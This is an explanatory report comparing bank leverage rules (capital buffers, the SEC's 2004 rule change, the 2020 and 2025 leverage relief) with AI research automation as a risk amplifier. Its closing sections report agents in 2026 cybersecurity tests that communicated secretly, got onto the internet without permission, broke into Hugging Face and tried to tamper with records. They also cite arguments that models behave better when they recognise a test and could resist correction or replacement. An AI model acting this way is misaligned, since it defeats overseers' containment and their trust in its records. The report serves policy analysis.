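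The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) reviews this evidence. In a study of 16 American banks, those with less spare capital above their requirements cut lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percentage points relative to the others. In the euro area, the quarter of banks with the least spare capital cut credit to firms by about 3.5 points relative to their peers. But a broader study of American banks found no significant relationship. In the Committee's own data, banks with more spare capital lent more, but this relationship was not significant after controlling for differences between banks.

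Banks avoid using their buffers partly because they worry about looking weak to investors. In five of 13 countries surveyed, a bank must also stop all payouts as soon as it falls below its combined buffers, instead of cutting them gradually. Nor can a bank be sure how its supervisor will react or how large its losses will become. When euro area banks choose how much capital to hold, they respond to buffers at least as strongly as to minimum requirements, which suggests that they treat a buffer as part of the minimum.

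Releasing the buffer removes some of these obstacles. If a bank holds exactly the 11% capital it must hold, including a countercyclical buffer of 2%, its first loss takes it below the requirement. If the regulator cuts that buffer to zero, the bank can lose 2% before it faces any restriction. The Committee found that cuts in capital requirements supported lending during the pandemic, although the evidence for countercyclical buffers is weaker, perhaps because few countries had built them up.

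The leverage ratio can undo part of a release. Suppose this bank has total exposure of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 30. The cut lowers its risk-weighted requirement from 3.3 to 2.7, but a leverage ratio of 3% still requires 3, so the release frees only 0.3 instead of 0.6. *How usable are capital buffers*, by Leitner, Dvorak and colleagues, finds that such overlapping requirements partly limited euro area banks' use of their buffers from 2016 to 2022. Britain's countercyclical leverage buffer, which the FPC has proposed to drop, reduces the problem because it falls when the risk-weighted buffer does. But it also has to rise in good times, which makes low-risk business more expensive for banks that the leverage ratio binds.

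### Planned and improvised releases

Loosening a limit in a crisis can be planned, or it can mean that the limit has failed. A planned release uses protection that the regulator built up for that purpose, and leaves a minimum in place. The regulator has also said beforehand who decides on the release and how firms will rebuild the buffer afterwards. The LDI standard fits this description fairly well, and so do the countercyclical buffers released in 2020 by most of the countries that had them.

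Other countries had no such buffer to release and cut different requirements instead, while American regulators temporarily excluded Treasuries from the bank leverage ratio. Such improvised relief may still help, since the Committee's evidence that lower requirements supported lending is not limited to planned releases. But the firms did not have to hold extra capital in good years to get this relief, and they may expect it again next time. Credit Suisse's decision to raise its limits for Archegos was worse, because Archegos had already exceeded the old limits for months and there was no crisis to justify raising them.

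The Bank of England also improvised when it bought gilts in 2022, but it limited the purchases to long-dated bonds and announced that they would end on October 14. It stopped buying on that date and had sold the bonds by the following January.

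## Keeping the limit in force: the 2004 SEC rule change and the bank leverage relief of 2020 and 2025

The Bank of England's gilt purchases had an end date, but regulators also loosen limits permanently, often in calm years and at the request of the firms concerned. The most notorious case is from 2004, when the SEC loosened its capital rule for the largest American investment banks. These banks had never faced a leverage cap of 12 or 15, although in the popular account the 2004 change removed one and so helped cause the crisis of 2007–09.

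### How the SEC measured capital before and after 2004

The SEC's net capital rule applies to broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves. It is meant to ensure that a failing firm can pay its customers and close down in an orderly way. Lehman Brothers and its rivals were holding companies that owned broker-dealers along with many other businesses, and the rule covered only the broker-dealers.

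A broker-dealer has to make two calculations. One is its net capital. It starts with its equity, adds certain loans whose lenders have agreed to be repaid only after other creditors, and subtracts assets it couldn't quickly turn into cash. The result is its tentative net capital. To get net capital, it then subtracts a haircut for each security it owns, in case the price falls before it can sell.

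The firm must also calculate how much net capital it needs, and the rule offers two methods. The basic method limits a firm's unsecured debt to 15 times its net capital and requires the firm to warn the SEC when the debt reaches 12 times. The alternative method requires net capital of $250,000 or 2% of what customers owe the firm, whichever is more. Most firms that hold customers' accounts use the alternative method, according to a 2009 report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress.

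Suppose a large broker-dealer has tentative net capital of $6 billion, owns $10 billion of shares and has lent its customers $50 billion. A 15% haircut on the shares reduces its capital by $1.5 billion, leaving net capital of $4.5 billion. It needs 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion.

The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) let a firm, with the SEC's approval, replace the fixed-percentage haircuts with an estimate from its own risk model. The model had to estimate the largest loss over ten trading days in all but the worst 1% of cases, and the firm multiplied the result by at least three. If the model in the example estimates that loss at 3% of the shares' value, the deduction is 9%, or $0.9 billion, and net capital rises to $5.1 billion. The firm could borrow to increase its shareholding from $10 billion to almost $17 billion before its net capital fell back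 to $4.5 billion. The $1 billion it needs would stay the same.

The SEC required a firm to have at least $1 billion of tentative net capital and $500 million of net capital, and to notify it if tentative net capital fell below $5 billion. Sirri (2009), who ran the SEC's trading and markets division, told the Senate that the $5 billion was in practice a hard minimum. The holding company also had to let the SEC supervise the whole group and had to calculate the group's capital every month by the Basel standards. Group-wide supervision suited the firms because the European Union wanted proof that someone supervised American groups as a whole. Five firms joined the programme: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

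### The story of the 12-to-1 cap

*Reading About the Financial Crisis*, Lo's review of 21 books, traces the popular account to an August 2008 article in American Banker by Lee Pickard, who had held Sirri's job in the 1970s and helped draft the original rule. Pickard wrote that before 2004 a broker-dealer could borrow only about 12 times its net capital. That October, the New York Times reported that Bear Stearns's leverage had risen to 33 after the change. A reader who combined the two figures would conclude that the SEC had let leverage almost triple.

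Prominent economists and lawyers repeated the story. Coffee (2009), a law professor, went further and told the Senate that the SEC had effectively abandoned the net capital rule and left the firms to regulate themselves.

But the two figures measure different things. The 12 is the warning level in the basic method, which ignores secured borrowing such as repo, and the large firms used the alternative method. The 33 is the leverage of an entire holding company, which the net capital rule had never limited. Sirri said in an April 2009 speech, quoted by Lo, that the SEC "did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004."

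The firms' own accounts also contradict the story. The table shows each firm's total assets divided by its equity at the end of its financial year, from figures the GAO compiled. The averages were calculated for this report.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
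| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Average | 29 | 21 | 24 | 26 | 31 |

The GAO points out that three of the four firms had more leverage in 1998 than in 2006. Bear Stearns, which is missing from the series, also had a leverage ratio above 28 in 1998. The firms didn't need the 2004 rule to reach such levels.

The choice of years makes the SEC look slightly better, though. By 2007, leverage at three of the four firms had passed its 1998 level, and average leverage had risen by almost half since 2003. The rule may have contributed to that rise.

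The timing only weakly supports the idea. More than half of the average increase in leverage between 2003 and 2006 came in 2004, before the programme started in 2005. Merrill Lynch's leverage was slightly lower in 2006 than in 2004, and its jump in 2007 may partly reflect losses rather than new borrowing.

SEC staff told the GAO that the firms generally did not use their lower haircuts to take larger positions. Most of their leverage came from customer loans, repo and stock lending, which add to total assets but expose the firm to little market risk. Officials at one firm said it hadn't joined in order to borrow more, although its haircuts did fall. The SEC staff and the firm's officials all had a reason to play down the rule's effect, so their accounts aren't conclusive. But they are consistent with how the calculation works, because the models changed only the deductions for risk, not the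 2% requirement.

The myth matters because it suggests the wrong remedy. Pickard wanted the SEC to consider putting all broker-dealers back under the traditional standards. That would have restored the fixed haircuts, but the leverage of 33 was at the holding companies, which would still have had no cap.

### What the SEC did get wrong

Some of the criticism is still valid, because the SEC knowingly weakened a safeguard. It expected the new method to reduce deductions for market and credit risk "substantially". It also let firms count some unsecured receivables and hard-to-sell securities as capital, and acknowledged that this would reduce the rule's liquidity standards. One of the 20 letters it received on the proposal questioned using models to the extent that they would lower capital requirements.

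The models themselves were unreliable. The GAO found that banks' models often relied on data from recent calm years, and may have shown risk falling while the danger from mortgage securities was growing. Multiplying the estimate by three helps only if the estimate is roughly right.

The SEC expected each group to maintain a risk-weighted capital ratio of at least 10%. According to SEC staff, all but one of the five firms stayed above that level during the crisis, and the exception later restored its ratio. The ratio was therefore not much use as a warning in 2008. The SEC had considered but rejected a plain leverage limit for the groups, partly because such a limit treats all assets as equally risky and encourages firms to move exposures off the balance sheet.

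Those are real drawbacks, but American bank holding companies already faced them. They generally needed a leverage ratio of at least 4%, which capped their leverage at 25. The definitions differ somewhat, but a cap of about 25 would have restrained Morgan Stanley from 2004 onwards and all four firms in the table by 2007. The SEC's larger mistake was probably to start supervising five huge groups without giving them a leverage limit.

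Supervision was also limited. SEC staff met the firms' risk managers every month, and their reviews led four firms to change their capital calculations. But they did not rate the firms' risk management or use a detailed risk assessment to decide where to focus. The SEC's inspector general concluded that the programme had failed, in part because it had no effective way to ensure that the firms kept enough capital. The division in charge rejected the report as "fundamentally flawed."

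Sirri, who led that division, nevertheless conceded in testimony reported by ThinkAdvisor (2009) that supervisors had not anticipated a run on a well-capitalised securities firm with good assets. They had set the firms' cash reserves to last a year without unsecured borrowing. These reserves were too small for a long crisis in which firms wrote down assets they couldn't sell and clearing agencies seized large amounts of collateral. The SEC ended the programme in September 2008. By then, all five firms had failed, found a buyer or become bank holding companies.

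### The surcharge of 2014 and the exclusion of 2020

After the crisis, American regulators put a plain limit on the leverage of the largest banking groups. *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), issued by the Federal Reserve, the OCC (which supervises national banks) and the FDIC (which insures deposits), recounts that the three agencies adopted the supplementary leverage ratio in 2013, with a 3% minimum, and added a surcharge, the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio (eSLR), in 2014. A global systemically important bank (GSIB) needed a ratio above 5% to avoid restrictions on its dividends and bonuses, and its insured bank subsidiaries needed 6% to count as "well capitalized". These ratios correspond to leverage of 20 and about 17.

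The ratio caused trouble during the rush to sell Treasuries in March 2020, when the main dealers, many of which belong to banks, were reluctant to buy more. Suppose a GSIB has capital of 5 and exposure of 100, of which 15 is in Treasuries and reserves (deposits at the Federal Reserve). Nervous customers deposit another 10, which the bank adds to its reserves. Its exposure rises to 110 and its ratio falls from 5% to about 4.5%. The bank now has to limit its payouts, raise capital or shrink, even though it has made no risky loan.

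On April 1, 2020, the Federal Reserve temporarily excluded Treasuries and reserves from the exposure of holding companies. In the example, this removes 25 from the calculation and raises the ratio to 5 ÷ 85, or 5.9%. The bank can then use new deposits to buy Treasuries without changing its ratio. It can also add 15 of ordinary loans and keep a 5% ratio, so the exclusion made room for riskier assets too.

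In May the three agencies offered the same treatment to subsidiary banks. A bank that chose it had to get approval before paying out capital. Both exclusions expired on March 31, 2021, as scheduled.

### What the rule of 2025 changed

The agencies proposed the permanent change four years later, in July 2025, and finalized it that November. It took effect on April 1, 2026, though banks could adopt it as early as January 1.

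The new rule replaces a GSIB's fixed 2% buffer with half of its "method 1" surcharge, which depends on features such as the firm's size and its connections to other firms. American rules calculate the surcharge in two ways and use the higher result for risk-weighted capital. The leverage buffer uses only method 1, which usually gives the lower result. Subsidiary banks get the same buffer as their parent, capped at 1%.

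| | Old requirement | New requirement, surcharge of 1% | New requirement, surcharge of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding company | 5% (leverage of 20) | 3.5% (about 29) | 4.25% (about 24) |
| Subsidiary bank | 6% (about 17) | 3.5% (about 29) | 4% (25) |

The subsidiary banks also now face a milder consequence for a shortfall. A bank below 6% used to lose its "well capitalized" status. A bank that falls into the new buffer faces limits on its payouts instead. The Federal Reserve's staff hope the change will make banks less likely to cut lending in a downturn.

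Aiken and colleagues estimate that the rule reduces the total Tier 1 capital the holding companies must have by $13 billion, or less than 2%. For their subsidiary banks, the reduction is about $219 billion. The figures differ so much because each company has to meet several capital rules at once, so lowering one requirement reduces the capital it must have only down to the level set by the next strictest rule.

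A hypothetical group has total exposure of 100 and a surcharge of 2.5%. The risk-weighted rule requires it to hold capital of 4.9. The old leverage rule required 5 and the new one requires 4.25, so the group's overall requirement falls only 2%, from 5 to 4.9. Its main bank has exposure of 80, and the risk-weighted rule requires the bank to hold 3.5. The old leverage rule required 4.8 (6% of 80) and the new one requires 3.2, so the bank's overall requirement falls by 1.3, from 4.8 to 3.5.

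The bank can pass the 1.3 up to its parent, but the group as a whole still needs 4.9, so the parent can pay only 0.1 of it to shareholders. The parent can move the rest to another subsidiary, such as a broker-dealer that trades Treasuries. The bank, whose deposits the government insures, then has less capital of its own to absorb losses. The Federal Reserve requires holding companies to support their banks, so the bank could get the capital back, but the parent's other businesses might need it at the same time.

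The rule also lowers two requirements for capital and debt that can absorb losses when a GSIB fails. The total requirement falls by about 5%, and the part the firm must meet with long-term debt falls by about 16%. The Bank of England justified a low capital benchmark partly by its confidence in this kind of debt, but the American rule lowers the leverage and debt requirements together.

### The dispute over the lower ratio

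The agencies relied mainly on the familiar argument that the leverage ratio should be a backstop, because a binding ratio encourages banks to favour risky assets over safe business such as Treasury dealing. They also wanted to reduce the need for emergency changes like the one in 2020.

Supporters also argued that the limit had tightened without any change to the rule. Over the past decade the government issued more debt and banks' deposits at the Federal Reserve grew, so large banks held more safe assets. One commenter thought the agencies had underestimated this growth when they set the original levels. On this view, the fixed limit had become stricter than its designers intended, and the 2025 rule only restored the intended strictness.

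The proposal drew about 40 comments. The objectors included members of Congress, academics, advocacy groups and a trade group for small banks. Some wanted the leverage ratio to be at least as important as the risk-weighted rule, because risk weights miss dangers such as the effect of rising interest rates on Treasuries. One commenter argued that a leverage rule has to bind in some cases to be effective.

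Others doubted that the ratio had limited Treasury dealing. One pointed out that insured banks and the main dealers had more than doubled their exposure to Treasuries, relative to other assets, within a decade. This shows that the old rule hadn't stopped banks from buying Treasuries in ordinary times, but it is weak evidence that they would have room for more in a panic, when the agencies most want them to buy. The objectors answered that banks could dip into their buffers in a panic. That is doubtful, because banks with little capital to spare seem to have held back in 2020.

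The objectors also expected banks to use the freed capital for other purposes, such as lending to hedge funds or paying shareholders. The fear about payouts seems exaggerated for now, because the banking groups must keep almost all of the capital. The fear about hedge funds is harder to dismiss, because the new ratio does not reserve the extra room for Treasury dealing. A bank will presumably use that room wherever it earns the most relative to the risk-weighted capital required.

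One commenter suggested fixing the incentive by raising the risk-weighted requirements instead, which would also have made the leverage ratio a backstop again, but with more capital in the system. Some proposed a buffer that falls temporarily in a crisis. Others preferred to rely on central clearing of Treasury trades, which lets a bank offset more of its trades against each other so that they take up less of its balance sheet. The agencies themselves had asked about excluding Treasuries held for trading, but decided against it. According to Aiken and colleagues, the lower levels already achieved the aim, and the ratio could keep treating all exposures alike.

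### Recalibration or erosion?

Regulators who set a limit without knowing where the danger begins should expect to correct it sometimes, in both directions. If they could never loosen it, they would be more reluctant to make it strict in the first place. But several changes that loosen the limit can each look reasonable and together remove most of it. The table applies five tests to the three American cases.

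| Test | 2004 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there new evidence? | Firms had developed risk models, but not tested them in a severe crisis | Treasury trading had broken down within weeks | The ratio had often become the binding rule; its effect on Treasury dealing is disputed |
| Did the regulator publish its reasoning before acting? | Yes, with a proposal and public comment | No, these were emergency rules | Yes, with estimates of the effect on capital |
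| Was there an end date? | No | Yes, and the regulators kept to it | No |
| Did another rule make up for the change? | SEC supervision of the whole group and a $5 billion threshold | Banks that opted in needed approval for payouts | No new rule; the existing risk-weighted rule takes over |
| Who wanted it? | The firms | The regulators, after dealers had held back | The regulators, with support from most large banks |

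Evidence for relaxing a leverage limit has to address the risk that the limit controls. In 2025 most of the evidence concerned the limit's costs, such as lost Treasury dealing. Those costs can justify a lower capital requirement, as the cost-benefit calculations show, but they give no reason to think that a leverage of 25 is safer than people believed in 2014. The agencies defend the change by arguing that total capital hardly falls, which is true of the banking groups but much less true of their bank subsidiaries.

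Publishing the reasoning lets others check it later, though it does not make the reasoning right. Readers can see from the SEC's own text whether it expected deductions to fall in 2004. They will also be able to compare the 2025 rule's effects with the estimates of $13 billion and $219 billion.

An end date is the easiest of the five to verify. It also means that those who want to keep the relief must persuade the regulators to act, as they had to when the exclusion expired in 2021. After a permanent change, that task falls to those who want the old limit back. An end date would suit the 2025 rule less well, since the growth in safe assets isn't temporary. A fixed review date could have some of the same effect if the regulators then had to report whether banks had used their extra room to trade Treasuries or to lend to hedge funds.

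Who wanted the change deserves less weight than it usually gets. In 2004 the SEC said openly that it was responding to the firms' requests. The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* lists letters from Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, and a group drawn from globally active financial institutions wrote the Securities Industry Association's letter (2004). Firms gain from looser rules, but they also know better than anyone what a rule costs them, and in 2025 they may well have been right about Treasury dealing. Their support is a reason to examine the answers to the other questions more closely.

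The same reasoning could also lead to a tighter limit for holding companies. Several supporters of the 2025 proposal wanted to cap the holding company buffer at 2%, so that it could never exceed the old level even if a firm's surcharge grew. The agencies did not adopt that cap, so a GSIB with a surcharge above 4% would face a stricter leverage requirement than before. They did cap the buffer for subsidiary banks at 1%, so those banks' requirement can't rise above 4% however large the group becomes.

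The 2004 change failed because the SEC gave up part of a mechanical deduction in exchange for supervision that was too weak to replace it. The 2025 change similarly depends on the risk-weighted rule to compensate for a lower leverage requirement. In the example, the group needs capital of 4.9 only because the risk-weighted rule requires it. If regulators later cut that requirement to 4.3, the group will need only 4.3, whereas the old leverage ratio would still have required 5.

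## Whether AI research automation amplifies risk as leverage does

Bank regulators disagree about how strict a leverage limit should be, but nobody disputes that borrowing magnifies losses, since this follows from arithmetic. No formula like L × x relates AI research automation to risk, so anyone who wants to limit it on the same grounds has to show both that it speeds up AI progress and that faster progress makes harm more likely or more severe.

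### How the feedback loop works

AI systems that write code and run experiments enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software improvements because a company can deploy a better model almost at once, while better chips take years to reach the data centre. Alan Chan wrote the paper with researchers from universities and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

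The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and his co-authors estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. At those rates, OpenAI's models could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error. This assumes that expert-level AI systems will cost no more to run than today's.

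Frontier AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, but 20 million artificial ones would not make progress thousands of times faster. Many would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same computers, and each discovery tends to make the next one harder. Progress will accelerate only if the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset this rising difficulty.

### Three ways to calculate the threshold

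Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β, where λ measures how much extra progress extra researchers bring and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. They assume that AI does all the research and that the workforce doubles whenever software quality doubles. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). With average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, r is about 1.39 and the growth rate rises by 31% per doubling, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

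In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. The bottom row uses a low value of r from the published range and keeps β at 1.01.

| r | Length of the ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | About two weeks | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 0.73 | 21 months | 8 years |

In the top row, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks by the end.

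*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress without needing to assume full automation. It uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 2% more capable, and that each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.6%. The strength of this feedback loop is 2 × 0.6, or 1.2. The paper then adds the direct effect of past discoveries, which may make new ones easier or harder to find. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even without more human researchers or more computers.

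This is the closest match to the fire sale, where the loop gain was also a product of two factors, the sales that a price fall forced and the effect of each sale on the price. Separate loops also reinforce each other, as the loss and margin spirals do. For example, an AI company can spend the revenue from a better model on more computers, which is a separate, slower loop.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates a recursive reproduction number, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

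R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here, a is how much a gain in AI research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. If a is 1.5, χ is 0.8 and σ is 1, then R is 1.2. If human reviewers can't keep up and χ drops to 0.6, R falls to 0.9, even though the AI systems are as good as before.

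With full automation and no delay, these three conditions are the same. The total elasticity becomes 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, and Burtsev's R becomes λ ÷ β, which is r. Their shared threshold of 1 therefore isn't independent evidence that AI research will cross it.

Below the threshold of 1, AI research automation only partly resembles a fire sale. With a loop gain of 0.48, each price fall is smaller than the last, and the price settles. With r at 0.73, the boost from any one improvement also fades, but research continues, and the software in the table still doubles nine times in eight years. AI can therefore still develop dangerous capabilities when r is below 1, even though runaway acceleration is ruled out.

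### Why self-amplification could begin unnoticed

R determines whether an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, but the length of the cycle limits how fast it can grow. Suppose a gain takes six months to lead to better research. If R is 1.05, the extra progress needs at least 14 cycles, or seven years, to double. If R is 2, it could double in six months. A company whose R had just passed 1 would look much like one making steady progress.

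Observers could also mistake a steep rise in test scores for proof that the loop is reinforcing itself. In Burtsev's basic model, more human researchers or more computers speed up progress without changing R. A fire sale would become apparent much sooner than a self-reinforcing research loop, since traders can respond to a price fall within hours.

Burtsev simulates how long it would take to reach AI with broad human-level competence, and then far more capable AI. He set the case without feedback to match expert surveys and chose the other feedback strengths for illustration, so the differences between rows matter more than the dates.

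| Feedback | Broad competence | Far greater ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 years | 96 years |
| R always below 1 | 21 years | 74 years |
| R slightly above 1 for a time | 13 years | 25 years |
| R far above 1 for a time | 4.5 years | 5 years |

Feedback that never reaches the threshold still makes the second level arrive 22 years earlier. In the rows where R passes 1, it later falls below 1 again because research keeps getting harder as the AI systems approach the limit of the current methods. A scientific breakthrough could raise that limit and start another episode.

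Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other company's improvements, through published research or shared tools. Their joint R is 1.1. A second identical bank strengthened the fire-sale loop in the same way. A supervisor who checked each company separately would miss this combined effect.

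### How strong the loop is today

The estimates of r come from historical data on three areas of AI research, before full automation. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, and a value above 1 would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1.

Chan and colleagues list several reasons to distrust even these ranges. The studies measure the research workforce by counting published authors. They also cover years when computing power grew rapidly, so they may credit researchers with progress that came from bigger computers, which would make r too high. Leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training could make r too low. And economists have tested such equations on industries that grow by a few percent a year, far slower than doubling every few months.

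Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a common scale. Their calculation has three inputs:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, so the return on research effort is about 1.
- The elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5 on their scale.
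- The third input is the extra research productivity that one more index point brings, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

For the product to exceed 1, each index point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that its AI made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of roughly 0.6. For the loop strength to reach 1, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

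Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average, and they expect the newest points to be worth more than the earlier ones.

The result is also sensitive to the first input. One of the estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return on it would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7% a point, below the 9% calculated above. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but the calculation can't show how close it is to becoming so.

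AI companies' internal figures give a clearer picture of how much work AI does than of how much it speeds up research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If this share measured working time, and the AI-completed work now took no time while the rest took as long as before, research would be about 35% faster. But a company could automate a large share of its tasks and still have to wait for the slowest ones.

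Experiments may be the slowest part of AI research, because they need computers as well as ideas. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion in AI progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from small experiments, but nobody knows how far this method extends. Training a new model can also take three months or more. If every round of improvement required a full training run, AI researchers could complete only about four rounds a year, however quickly they worked. Companies can avoid part of this delay by improving a model they have already trained.

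AI may also help with only some of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing power, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too.

More data might not settle the dispute, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress tend to regard a bottleneck as a temporary fault in the software around the model, while people who expect slow progress think AI has so far automated the easy tasks. The two groups also disagreed about whether AI that excels at AI research would be good at much else. If it needed large amounts of new data for every other field, the outside world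 would have some time to respond.

### Where the comparison holds

Leverage enlarges losses from any source, and many researchers think of automation in a similar way. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The idea that automation would amplify the other risks came up in 18 interviews, and one participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models."

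These numbers don't show what AI researchers in general believe. The interviewers invited 182 people and spoke to 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts, an AI safety training programme or recommendations from other participants. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen the newest systems, but their employers benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen interviews, although only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. The interviews took place before the rise in automation that Anthropic reported in 2026.

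Companies may also automate too much for the same reason that banks may borrow too much. A small bank bears little of the damage when its asset sales lower prices for everyone. An AI company that speeds up its research gets most of the commercial benefit, but leaves everyone with less time to prepare. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. The parallel with banks is an inference from their account. Economists have tried to measure the harm that fire sales do to others, but nobody has measured the equivalent harm from research automation.

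### Why equal acceleration can still be dangerous

Automation can speed up the development of protections as well as hazards. Automated research might produce better vaccines or fix the flaws that hackers exploit, whereas borrowing more never makes a bank's assets safer.

Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months of research away. A safeguard needs 12 months of research and then 9 months of manufacturing and distribution, so it is ready after 21 months, three months ahead of the danger. If automation makes all research four times as fast, the danger arrives after 6 months. The safeguard takes 3 months of research but still needs 9 months of manufacturing and distribution, so it is ready after 12 months, six months too late. Automation has sped up both kinds of research equally, but the world is less safe. In this example, the safeguard's lead disappears once research is a third faster than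 today.

A safeguard's lead time over the danger it addresses is the closest equivalent to equity. It absorbs some acceleration before anyone gets hurt, as equity absorbs some losses. Unlike equity, it doesn't appear on a company's balance sheet, and a company can't rebuild it by retaining earnings. Nobody can measure it reliably, because that would require knowing when both the safeguard and the danger will arrive.

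If automation also made manufacturing and distribution four times as fast, the safeguard would be ready after a little over 5 months and would still come first. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace in cybersecurity, where both sides work mostly with software, though slow organisations might hold it back. They worry more about biology, because a virus spreads by itself but people have to make and deliver each dose of a vaccine.

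Automation may not speed up capabilities research and safety research equally. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that it favours work on capabilities over work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. An automated researcher can score its progress in coding or mathematics, but honesty is much harder to score, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. This is plausible, but some safety work seems possible to automate. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety problem. That success is weak evidence about the rest of the field, which includes questions as basic as what it means for a system to be aligned.

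### Weaker oversight is a separate harm

Lermen imagines 10,000 AI researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. This ratio doesn't prove that oversight would fail, since nobody reads everything that human researchers write either. But people would have to rely on summaries from other AI systems, and they might stop checking those summaries after finding no mistakes for a while.

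In 2026, AI agents escaped their supervisors' control during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to complete the tests in isolation from one another, but agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. The agents were not doing AI research, so the incident is evidence of weak containment but not of a research loop.

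A limit on the speed of AI research would only partly address this risk. It would give people more time to check the work, but a company that checks nothing would still be dangerous. Credit Suisse's failure to act on what it knew about Archegos is a distant parallel from leverage. The bank's neglect made the losses larger, but the swaps themselves had no ability to evade supervision.

### Unwinding, few companies and no past crises

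A bank with too much debt can sell assets or raise equity until its leverage is back to normal, but discoveries can't be reversed this way. Even if a company stops using a model, its researchers still know how they built it, and competitors may have learned the method. In Burtsev's simulations, AI stays ahead of where it would have been without feedback, even after self-amplification ends. Lermen's more extreme worry is that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could resist correction or replacement, preventing its developers from going back to an older model.

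When many banks reduce their leverage at once, they can cause the fire sale that regulators want to avoid. A pause in AI research doesn't force anyone else to sell assets, so regulators could tighten a limit on AI research automation during an emergency with less risk of making the emergency worse.

There are also far fewer frontier AI companies than banks. Field and colleagues count five, compared with 29 global systemically important banks and thousands of smaller ones. With so few companies, supervisors could get to know each one well, but researchers could hardly repeat the study that compared the two capital ratios across 8,500 American banks.

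Economists had almost 150 years of data on banks, and it did not support the theory that more capital prevents crises. Automated AI research has no record of past crises to study, so if a theory about it were wrong in a similar way, nobody would yet have the evidence to correct it.

### The dispute over a separate category

One argument for regulating AI research automation separately is that companies use their newest models internally first, so research could accelerate a great deal before outsiders see a product. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report. If automation brings several dangers forward at once, the rules for individual dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, may all arrive late. Lermen also wants researchers to treat automation as a distinct safety problem,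 because it makes oversight and alignment difficult as well as speeding up research.

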